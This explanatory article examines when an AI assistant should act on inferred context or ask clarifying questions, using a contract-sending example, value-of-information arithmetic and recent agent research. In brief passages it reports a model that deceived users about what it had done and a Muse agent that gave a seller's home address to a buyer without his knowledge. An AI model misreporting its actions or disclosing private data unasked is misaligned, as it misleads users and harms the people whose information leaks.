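# How much an AI assistant should infer from context before asking the user

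## What is ambient context, and what can an assistant do with it?

An AI assistant is a program, now usually a large language model with access to other software, that carries out requests people make in ordinary language. Those requests tend to be incomplete. Suppose the owner of a small design studio types "Send Sam the contract" to an assistant that can read and send her email. Her address book lists Sam Lee, a client, and Sam Novak, an illustrator the studio sometimes hires. Sam Lee wrote on Tuesday to ask when the paperwork would arrive, while Sam Novak hasn't written since the spring. A human secretary would probably send the contract to Sam Lee without asking, and would probably be right. But if the owner meant Sam Novak, a client would see what the studio pays its illustrators.

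Designers of such an assistant have to decide when it should act on evidence like Tuesday's email and when it should ask the user. Asking about everything would save the user very little work, but an assistant that never asks will eventually make a serious mistake, such as sending a contract to the wrong person.

### Where the unstated information comes from

Tuesday's email is a piece of ambient context, meaning information that the user did not state in the request but that the assistant can reach. The email came from a tool, which here means any account, file store or search function the assistant can query. Ambient context also comes from history, which includes earlier conversations and any notes the assistant kept from them. If the owner had the assistant reword the payment clause for Sam Lee last week, that conversation is evidence too. The third source is the environment, which is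 what the assistant can detect about the user's situation at the time of the request through the screen, location, clock or a sensor. For example, the owner might have a contract with Sam Lee's name on it open as she types.

Each source can mislead in a different way. The screen is up to date, but people often have things open that are unrelated to their request. Stored notes become outdated. An inbox is full of text that other people wrote, so Tuesday's email shows what Sam Lee wants, which is only indirect evidence of what the owner wants.

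The evidence can still be very useful. In September 2026, the journalist Casey Newton tried one of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as sending messages or editing files. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the agent helped fill out a document for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. If it had asked Newton for each of those facts, he would more or less have filled out the document himself.

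People leave out what they expect the listener to know already. Psychologists and linguists, Herbert Clark among the best known, use the term "common ground" for what two people both know and know they share. Someone talking to a business partner who was at Tuesday's meeting with their client can just say "Sam", and "Sam Lee, our client" would sound odd.

Common ground between an assistant and its owner is unreliable, because the assistant can have access to a fact without the two of them sharing it. The assistant may have Tuesday's email while the owner has forgotten that it reads her inbox. She may also be thinking of a phone call with Sam Novak an hour ago, of which the assistant has no record. She thought "Sam" was clear, but the assistant has what looks like strong evidence that she meant Sam Lee, and it can't tell from that evidence that the decisive fact is missing.

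Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem long before language models. Bill Schilit and colleagues introduced the term "context awareness" in 1994 for devices that sense their surroundings and react to them. The usual example is a phone that infers from the room it is in and its owner sitting down that a meeting is under way, and then rejects unimportant calls. If the phone is wrong, its owner misses a call, but an assistant with access to an email account can do more damage by acting on the same kind of inference.

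### Five ways to handle the gap

With the request, the two Sams and Tuesday's email to go on, the assistant has five options.

The assistant can act silently, sending the contract to Sam Lee and reporting only that the job is done. This is the quickest and least troublesome option if the guess is right. When the guess is wrong, the owner finds out from one of the Sams, possibly days later.

An assistant can act on a stated assumption, a guess that it tells the user about so that she can correct it: "Sent to Sam Lee, who asked for it on Tuesday." She only has to read one line, but how much it helps depends on whether she can still fix the mistake. If the assistant guessed wrong about a file format, she can have it convert the file again, but a sent email is hard to recall. Announcing the action before taking it gives her time to correct the assumption: "This goes to Sam Lee in ten minutes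 unless you stop it." Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a similar guideline from the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

A stated assumption also relies on the assistant reporting truthfully. If a user can't trust the message "Sent to Sam Lee", reading it doesn't protect them. Truthful reporting can't be taken for granted. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, as Newsroom America reported.

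Or the assistant can do the reversible part of the task first. It finds the contract, attaches it to an email with a covering note, and leaves the email in the drafts folder. Nearly all of this work is the same whichever Sam the owner meant, and she can change the address before the email is sent. The assistant has to know where the reversible part ends, which is easy here because nothing leaves the studio until the email is sent. It is harder with a shared folder or a calendar that notifies other people of every change, where a draft that seems harmless may already have reached someone.

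The obvious next step is often to look for more context. The assistant could open the contract to see whose name is on it, which might settle the matter in a second without bothering anyone. But if the file turns out to be a blank template, the assistant has spent time and read another of the owner's documents without getting closer to an answer. Searching further takes more time, and it becomes more intrusive as the assistant moves from the contract to old messages and private notes.

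Finally, it can ask, "Sam Lee or Sam Novak?" The owner's answer is better evidence than anything in the inbox, because she is the one person who knows. But she has to stop what she is doing to answer, and the contract is delayed until she replies. If she has gone into a meeting, that could be two hours.

A sensible assistant would often combine several of these options. It might open the contract, find no name, prepare the draft, and then ask her with the draft attached, so that she can finish the job with a one-word reply. The best combination depends on how likely Sam Lee is to be the intended recipient, how much harm a misdirected contract would do, and how much the owner minds being asked.

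### What a request can lack

An underspecified request leaves out something needed to carry it out as the user wants, and the missing piece isn't always a name. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies how the value of an answer changes as an agent gets further into a task. It sorts the gaps into four kinds, using a scheme from LHAW, a set of deliberately underspecified tasks that Pu and colleagues built for testing agents.

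A request can leave the goal unclear, so that the assistant can't tell what the finished work should be. For example, the owner may want Sam to sign the contract or only to comment on it. A request can also leave out an input, which Gulati and colleagues define as an unspecified data source. For instance, there may be two versions of the contract in the folder. The doubt about the two Sams fits best here as well, if "input" can mean any detail the action needs. A request can omit a constraint, which is a rule or threshold the work must respect, such as a rule that the studio's lawyer sees every contract above a certain sum before it goes out. Finally, a request can assume knowledge of the field or the firm, for instance that contracts with illustrators always come with a schedule of image rights. Gulati and colleagues call this last kind "context", but "background knowledge" is a safer name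 because ambient context may supply any of the four.

The border between background knowledge and the user's goal is not sharp. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that has to write a quarterly report and spends 30 actions building the wrong table before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at step two could have saved that work. Someone in the finance department would call the missing fact background knowledge, because everybody there knows which quarters are meant, while an outsider would more likely say the goal was unclear.

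Even so, the sorting is useful, because ambient context helps more with some kinds than others. Gulati and colleagues reason that an agent can partly work out missing inputs by exploring, which fits the Sam case, where the files and the inbox hold plenty of clues. Constraints are harder to discover. A rule about the lawyer may leave no trace until somebody breaks it, and an assistant that doesn't suspect the rule exists has no reason to look for it. A mistaken goal misdirects every later action, whereas a wrong input spoils only the steps that use it.

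LHAW also grades gaps by what happens if the agent carries on without asking. Some are benign, and the agent succeeds anyway, while others are critical to the outcome, and the task fails. In between are divergent gaps, where the agent produces something valid that the user didn't intend. Sending a contract to the wrong Sam is an example, and this kind of mistake is hard to catch. If the address book held no Sam, the assistant would hit an error and stop. With two Sams, the email goes to a valid address with the right attachment, and the software reports no error.

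### Clarifying questions and permission prompts

An assistant may ask a clarifying question, such as "Sam Lee or Sam Novak?", before or during a task to find out what the user wants. It shows a permission prompt, such as "Allow the assistant to send this email?", to get the user's approval for a particular action it is about to take. The two are easy to confuse because both interrupt the user and both may end in a click.

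It can be sensible for an assistant to ask for approval even when the request is clear. If the owner had written out Sam Lee's full name and the name of the file, the assistant would know what she wanted, but the studio might still want a person to approve anything sent outside it. The ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in July 2025 followed this type of rule. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that ChatGPT "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". Under that rule, whether the agent asks depends on how much the action matters, regardless of how sure it is that it has understood the user.

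A permission prompt can also fail to catch a misunderstanding. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. If the assistant had first asked for permission to change files on the desktop, the user would have agreed, since tidying a desktop involves changing files, and the assistant would still have deleted them. The Spec's remedy is for the assistant to consider which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

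A carefully written approval prompt can also help the owner catch a wrong guess. "Send contract_v3.pdf to Sam Lee?" shows the file and the recipient, so she may notice that the assistant picked the wrong Sam, if she reads it. She couldn't catch that mistake from "Allow the assistant to send this email?" because it leaves out both details.

### Agents that act between messages

For a long time, most people used language models through chatbots, which answer a prompt and then wait for the next one. Agents run the same sort of model in a loop, which lets them take further steps while the user isn't watching (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*). In the autumn of 2026, Meta and OpenAI both released always-on personal agents of this kind.

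Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent for people aged 18 and over, on 8 September (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent has a dedicated computer on Meta's servers with its own browser, works across the apps people use every day and learns from their conversations. It can also connect to and control a user's email, calendar or health information (Albergotti, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, 2026). When a user makes a request, Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user has authorised it. A separate agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse does nothing online without approval (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026).

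OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Users give a dot goals and define what it may do on its own, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026). Only the more expensive ChatGPT plans included dots at first, but OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December.

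These products make the Sam problem larger and more common. An agent with access to a user's email, calendar and thousands of apps has far more evidence to infer from, and far more ways to act on a bad inference. Sometimes there is no request to interpret. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot infers the goal and looks up the policy on its own, and asks permission only for the step that affects the outside world.

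Few people would object to that refund, but other inferences are less safe. Newton's dot turned down a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule. A calendar is good evidence of a clash, but it seldom records whether the user would rather move the other appointment. An always-on agent also tends to face such decisions when the user is away. The studio owner was at her keyboard when she typed "Send Sam the contract", so answering a question would have taken her a few seconds. A question that comes up at three in the morning holds up the work until the user wakes up, which gives the designer a reason to let the agent guess. Guesses have already gone badly wrong for Muse users. One seller's agent gave his home address to a buyer without his knowledge.

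OpenAI now expects its models to infer more. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company argued that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly cover the situation. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Spec sets out how the models ought to behave, and OpenAI admits that the models in actual use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*.

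## When is a question worth its cost?

The studio owner's assistant has good evidence that "Sam" means Sam Lee, and it could make sure by interrupting her to ask. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz treated this kind of choice as a calculation. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar software. Whenever the user opened a message, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut then filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

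### Acting, asking or doing nothing

LookOut chose whichever of these options had the highest expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the user. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

If LookOut can't ask questions, there are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants an appointment or doesn't, and LookOut either acts or doesn't. Horvitz rates each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. As a made-up example, suppose that when the user wants an appointment, it is worth 1 if LookOut acts and 0.5 if she has to make it herself. When she doesn't want one, an unwelcome calendar window is worth 0.2 and being left alone is worth 0.9. If p is the probability that she wants an appointment, acting is worth p + 0.2(1 − p) on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.5p + 0.9(1 − p). The two are equal when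 p is about 0.58, so LookOut should act above that probability and do nothing below it.

A question adds two outcomes. Suppose asking is worth 0.9 if the user wants the appointment, since answering takes a moment, and 0.7 if she doesn't, since a question is less annoying than an unwanted window. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that she wants the appointment is below 0.33, ask if it is between 0.33 and 0.83, and act if it is above 0.83.

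The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is deep in other work, an unwelcome window is more disruptive, so LookOut should require stronger evidence before opening one. It should act on weaker evidence when she is in a hurry, because doing nothing is then worse for her.

### The value of an answer

Horvitz gives asking a question its own utility, like any other action. Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to derive that utility from what the answer would let someone do, and they called it the value of information. It is how much the expected outcome improves if the assistant learns the answer before acting.

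The calculation starts from a belief, meaning a probability for each thing the user might want. For every available action, the assistant averages the utility over that belief, and the best of these averages is the value of acting now. Next it goes through the possible answers to its question. Each answer would change the belief and perhaps the best action, so each has its own value of acting afterwards. The assistant averages those values, weighting each by how likely the answer is, and subtracts the value of acting now:

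Value of information = average value of acting after the answer − value of acting now

An assistant should ask a question only if the answer would improve its actions enough to justify the cost of asking. An answer that wouldn't change what the assistant does is therefore worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can also be valuable because it changes what the assistant is authorised to do, which is the case with permission prompts.

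For the contract, let p be the probability that the owner means Sam Lee. A right recipient is worth G = 10, a wrong one costs L, and a question costs c = 1 and settles the matter. Sending the contract to Sam Lee at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. Asking first is worth G − c, because the contract then always goes to the right person. Acting is better when

pG − (1 − p)L > G − c

which rearranges to (1 − p)(G + L) < c. The left side is the value of information, the chance of a mistake times the gap between a good outcome and a bad one. Solving for p gives the rule: act if p > 1 − c/(G + L).

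Suppose the assistant is 95% sure. Let L = 40 for sending the contract to the wrong Sam, which is serious, and L = 2 for saving a draft with the wrong address, which is a nuisance. For simplicity, let a correct draft also be worth 10.

| Action | Cost of a mistake (L) | Threshold | Value of acting at p = 0.95 | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the contract | 40 | 0.98 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Save a draft | 2 | 0.92 | 9.4 | 9 |

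With the same evidence and doubt, the assistant should ask before sending but not before drafting. The cost of the question matters just as much. If the owner is in a meeting and an interruption costs 5, the confidence needed to send without asking drops to 0.90, and the assistant should send.

These calculations assume that a model reporting 95% confidence is right 95% of the time. Suppose it reports 0.99 but is right only 85% of the time in cases like this one. Since 0.99 is above the 0.98 threshold, it sends without asking. The expected value at its reported confidence is 9.5, but the true average is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5, compared with 9 for asking. The same overconfidence does much less harm if the model prepares a draft, which averages 8.2.

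Too little confidence is a less serious fault than too much. An assistant that asks when it should have acted loses at most 1, the loss assigned here to asking a question. An overconfident assistant's loss has no such limit, because it grows with L. So if a designer doesn't know how accurate the model's probabilities are, it makes sense to lower them before actions that could do serious damage.

### Trying it with language models

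LookOut had to estimate the probability of only one goal, but a language model may face many possible goals. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates the probability of each goal itself. At each turn, it writes down these probabilities and drafts a few closed questions. For each question, it predicts how a user with each goal would reply, then re-estimates the probabilities as if that reply had arrived. The program computes the value of every question, subtracts the cost, and asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

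Dong and colleagues tried this in four domains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both now old models. In the first, the model played 20 Questions to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the third, it had to predict which of three flights a user would choose after seeing five of their earlier choices. The fourth was a shopping task in which the researchers had removed details from the request, so "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

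The researchers compared the method with four others. One never asked, one always asked a set number of questions, one let the model ask when it was unsure, and one kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. For the set number and the threshold, the researchers tried several settings and kept the best. This favored those two methods, since a developer wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

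The paper reports that value of information matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The largest gain, 1.36 points, came from runs in which Gemini-2.5-Flash played the animal and diagnosis games at five different question costs.

| Cost of a question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
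| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The arithmetic in the paper's tables implies that each score is the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so a perfect score would be 20. On that scale, a gain of 1.36 is useful but modest. The paper places this gain in "high-cost settings", but the method lost by 0.90 and 0.96 at the two highest costs. The bottom row is the most worrying because its score is below zero. With accurate estimates, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, because it asks only when a question's expected benefit exceeds its cost. The negative score means that the model was overestimating the value of the answers.

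The paper's other tables show three smaller shortfalls. With GPT-4.1, value of information scored 14.14 in the games at a cost of 0.01, against 14.40 for always asking the most questions, and each model fell 0.01 or 0.02 short in the shopping task at a cost of 0.05. If those count as matches, the two large losses are the only failures, which agrees with the figure of 18 of 20. So when the cost per question is low, the method does about as well as the best-tuned alternative without any tuning, but the evidence suggests it does worse when the cost is high.

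### Why a fixed confidence threshold fails

A simpler design would have the assistant ask whenever its confidence is below some fixed level, such as 0.95. In the studio, it would then ask too rarely before sending contracts and too often before saving drafts. At 0.96 confidence, it sends the contract and scores 8 on average, when asking would have scored 9. At 0.94, it asks the owner about a draft and scores 9, when saving the draft without asking would have averaged 9.28. Raising the level to 0.98 would reduce the number of wrongly sent contracts but add needless questions about drafts, and lowering it to 0.92 would do the reverse.

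Dong and colleagues give two examples from their games, in which each question costs 0.05. In the animal game, the model was only 55% sure of an alpaca after eight questions, but a right answer was worth just 1 and another question would have gained about 0.05. The value-of-information method stopped there and was right. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In the diagnosis game, the model was 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, but it was wrong. Another question was worth 0.70, fourteen times its cost, so the method continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation. These two conversations were chosen to show that the decision to ask depends on the stakes as well as the model's confidence, but this also follows from the formula.

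A model's confidence also doesn't distinguish ambiguity in the request from gaps in the model's knowledge. Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that a clarifying question helps only with ambiguity. If the owner asks how much notice Norwegian law requires in a contract like Sam Novak's, the model's confidence may be very low, but asking what she means won't help. Zhang and Choi instead had models simulate several conversations about the same request and measured how much the users' intentions varied between them. In four of six combinations of model and task, this worked better than other measures of uncertainty for identifying the requests where clarification would help.

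Even a perfect measure of ambiguity doesn't show whether the answer to a question would change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether Sam Lee will sign a contract on paper or on screen. Asking would have high information gain, meaning it would remove a lot of uncertainty, but the contract would go to the same address either way. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of one assistant, which pursued value of information, pursued information gain, or asked until uncertainty fell below a set level. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, all three gave answers of similar quality, but the two that only tracked uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the one that pursued value of information.

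In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, the value-of-information assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Language models played the users in both tests, so the results don't show how real people would respond to either assistant.

### Being corrected, or looking it up

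The user can often correct a wrong guess, as the owner can with a draft. If noticing and fixing a wrong address subtracts 3 from the value of the outcome, a wrong guess is still worth 10 − 3 = 7, because the draft ends up with the right recipient. Acting now then loses (1 − p) × 3 on average, while asking loses 1. The assistant should therefore go ahead whenever p is above two thirds, well below the 0.92 it needed when a wrong draft went uncorrected.

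Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included such corrections in their calculation. When their simulated users could correct an answer, the value-of-information assistant asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. That total rose with every other method. The argument only covers mistakes that the user notices in time, so it doesn't apply to most misdirected emails.

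The assistant can also look for the answer before asking. Suppose opening the contract costs 0.2 in time and computing, and there is a 60% chance that the name inside settles which Sam she means. If it doesn't, the assistant asks. This plan is worth 10 − 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = 9.4, compared with 9 for asking straight away. In general, searching first is better if the chance of success times the cost of the question exceeds the cost of the search. The cost of the search should include how much the owner minds having her files read.

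Each failed search makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a formula for this. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds an existing answer half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search has a 21% chance after one failure and a 4% chance after four, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

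### Many agents, one person

Someone who runs several agents at once also has to divide her attention among their questions. Wang, Liu and Wang built a mathematical model of this problem. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search for that information or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. It can also send a question to the person, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns a penalty for each period a task remains unfinished, and for each search, interruption and answer. A question stays open until the person answers it, but the agent can withdraw it if a search succeeds first.

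One result is that an agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because searching for the answer takes time away from that work, whereas waiting for a reply doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, giving an agent one extra unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75, and this is the most efficient way to run the task. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's time.

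Another result is that no agent can work out its place in the queue from its own task alone. For example, task A might be urgent, with an answer that is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If those are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only she can resolve, she should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave her free for C.

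Since the exact solution becomes unmanageable with many tasks, Wang, Liu and Wang solve every pair of tasks exactly and use the results to estimate the cost of the delay that each task causes the others. They tested this policy on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and 1.87% above in the worst case. It was 18% lower than the cost of always asking about the most urgent task first, and 29% lower than that of having each agent search once and then ask. It was only 1.1% lower than when each agent planned sensibly but ignored the others. That gap grew to 12% with 48 tasks, so coordination matters mostly to people who run many agents.

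In another experiment, agents running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol carried out purchasing tasks in which each had to pick a supplier without knowing the delivery deadline. They always picked correctly. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, agents that coordinated saved 11% on average compared with agents that ignored each other, though the savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, coordination saved nothing.

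The person in this experiment was a script that always gave the right answer. The model also leaves out guessing, since an agent can't finish until it finds the missing fact or someone supplies it. It can show how to ration questions among agents, but it doesn't cover the studio's original choice between sending and asking.

### Who decides what a mistake costs?

The studio example assigned a misdirected contract a penalty of 40, a number nobody measured. The owner has probably never thought about how much it matters to her that a client doesn't see an illustrator's fee. LookOut addressed this problem by providing default utilities and letting users change them or set the thresholds directly. Few people will do that for every kind of action an agent can take.

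Defenders can reply that rough numbers are enough. At 95% confidence, the assistant should ask whenever L is above 10, so it makes no difference whether L is 40 or 400. Precision matters only near the threshold, where asking and not asking are worth nearly the same and the wrong choice does little harm. Horvitz also argues that anyone who sets a threshold directly has assumed some set of utilities, even without writing them down. A company whose assistant never asks has likewise assumed that mistakes do very little harm.

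That reply is good, but it doesn't settle whose harm counts. If Sam Novak's fee reaches a client, Novak is harmed too, but that harm affects the decision only if someone includes it in L. The cost of a question is just as hard to determine. Dong and colleagues assigned every question the same cost, while researchers who measure interruptions find that the cost to people depends on when they are interrupted.

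### Are the model's probabilities good enough?

The overconfident model in the worked example resembles a real one. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a quiz on reading charts. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro had an average stated confidence of 97.8 out of 100 and got 84% of the answers right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average of 97.9 and got 97% right. A rule that relied on stated confidence would treat the two models alike, although Gemini was wrong more than five times as often.

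The gap between a model's confidence and its success rate is larger on harder tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. Khaitan (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model choose open geometry problems that it thought it could probably solve. Its average forecast for the 87 problems in the final test was 62%, and it solved 10%. That gap is probably larger than usual, because a model that chooses problems by its own confidence tends to pick those where it overestimates its chances, but an assistant that acts only when its confidence is high selects tasks in much the same way.

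Models may also fail to act on their own confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question.

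One remedy is to take the decision away from the model. When the same researchers applied the expected-utility rule from outside, using each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored better on a very hard exam with high penalties. GPT-5-mini, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every model still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because the rule couldn't make up for bad probabilities.

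Defenders can also correct the probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents still tended to do better when they stated higher confidence. It therefore recommends recalibration, replacing each stated probability with the past success rate for that figure. If the studio's assistant has been right 85% of the time when it stated 0.99, it should use 0.85, and it will then ask before sending. Recalibration requires a record of past mistakes, but a contract sent to the wrong Sam may never enter that record, because the software reports a successful delivery.

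### Looking only one question ahead

The methods of Dong and colleagues and of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues evaluate each question as if the assistant will act right after the answer, so the assistant can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose it doesn't know which of two Sams the owner means or which of two versions of the contract to send, and the options are equally likely in each case. Sending the right version to the right Sam is worth 10, any mistake is worth -40, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant learns only the recipient, it still has a 50% chance of sending the wrong version and should still do nothing, so the question appears worthless. The same is true of asking only about the version. Asking both questions subtracts 2 but lets the assistant gain 10, yet an assistant that looks only one question ahead asks neither.

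This happens in realistic planning tasks too. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 such tasks, in which the agent lacked facts that a person could supply, and used optimisation software to compute how much each fact could affect the plan. In a task about scheduling shared rides, a rule that no ride may last longer than 25 minutes had no effect on its own. Once the agent knew the other missing facts, not knowing the rule could make its plan up to 14% worse than the best one. Another missing fact, that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00, could affect the plan by 35% on its own but by less than 1% once the agent knew the others.

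Planning through every possible series of questions would solve this, but the number of series grows too fast to compute. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe their one-step estimate as "tractable but myopic". In simple cases the assistant can avoid this problem by treating a pair of questions as one. Asking "Sam Lee or Sam Novak, and version 2 or 3?" interrupts the owner once, and if that is little more of a burden than a single question, the pair is worth nearly 9. Gulati and colleagues note that the value of an answer also depends on how far the task has progressed.

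## How well does context reveal what a user wants?

The calculations above assumed that the studio assistant was 95% sure "Sam" meant Sam Lee. In practice, the assistant has to estimate that probability from an email, an open file and perhaps some old notes, none of which was written to explain today's request.

### From observations to a reading of the request

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that makes this kind of inference in separate steps, so it's fairly easy to see where each one can go wrong. The program's output is called a general user model. The program starts with observations, such as screenshots, notifications and emails. A language model turns these into claims about the user, written as ordinary sentences. For example, it might infer from a wedding invitation on the screen that the user has been invited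 to a friend's wedding, and also that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.

The model then rates its confidence in each claim. The invitation is on the screen, so the first claim gets 1.0. Nobody mentioned a suit, so the second gets 0.4. It also estimates how quickly each claim will go out of date. "Is a PhD student" should stay true for years, while "is debugging a memory leak" may be false by the evening.

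When a new claim comes in, the program searches for older claims on the same subject and revises them. In one of the paper's examples, it has recorded, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. When the user then sends ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the program rewrites this as a claim that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and raises its confidence to 10.

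Finally, when a request arrives, the program retrieves the claims that seem relevant, favouring recent ones, and passes them to a language model with the request. The paper's example is "help me with this section". An ordinary chatbot would have to ask which section, but the program had recorded that the user was working on the Applications section and had recently read an essay on calm computing, so the language model could start drafting a paragraph for that section.

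*Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a similar agent with one useful addition. Besides screenshots and longer-term claims, the model receives a record of whether the user accepted, dismissed or ignored its last few suggestions, so a bad inference can at least count as evidence against the next one.

An assistant can be confident that a claim is true without being confident enough to act. The studio's assistant can be certain that Sam Lee wants the paperwork and still doubt that the owner meant Sam.

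### What an unbroken vase reveals

Context can also reveal preferences that nobody has expressed. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice do anything, but it can infer that she probably wants the vase intact, because she has been walking around the room for some time without breaking it.

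Their algorithm considers various things Alice might care about. For each one, it simulates how she would have behaved before the robot arrived and works out how likely she would have been to leave the room as it is now. As a made-up example, suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have broken it by now with 90% probability, and someone who did care with 1% probability. If the robot initially thinks Alice is equally likely to care or not, seeing the vase intact raises the probability that she cares to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10), or about 91%.

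The robot learns very little from the carpet in the same room, since it would look the same whether or not Alice cared about carpets. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a later paper that treats many kinds of human behaviour as evidence of preferences, describes a case where a carpet is informative. If people could reach their goal by crossing a carpet or taking a paved path, and the carpet is pristine, they must have been avoiding it. An observation is informative when a person with different wishes would probably have left things in a different state.

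Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small simulated worlds, comparing it with robots that followed only the stated goal, avoided changing anything, or avoided closing off future options. In one world, a toy train ran around a track. The robot that avoided all change stepped on the train and broke it, because a broken train stays where it is. The inferring robot walked around the train. In another world, the inferring robot had no stated goal, but it saw apples in a basket near some trees and harvested more. It also put a fresh battery in the train when the train needed one, which the two cautious robots did only if keeping the train running was part of their stated goal.

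The robot failed in the fifth world, where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She wouldn't have broken it even if she didn't care about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact. It walked straight through the vase, while both cautious robots avoided it.

These were toy worlds, and the researchers told the robot how the world worked and which features might matter. The reasoning still applies to the studio's unwritten rule that its lawyer sees every large contract. If the studio has sent out twenty large contracts, all with the lawyer's comments in the margin, the assistant can infer the rule much as the robot infers that Alice likes her vase. But the assistant can't take a lack of evidence for the rule as a sign that there isn't one if the studio has never sent a large contract.

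### How accurate are the claims?

Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people feed their last 200 emails into the program. Each person then judged 30 claims, ten from the full program and ten from each of two simpler versions. They rated 76% of the full program's claims as correct, including every claim with the maximum confidence score.

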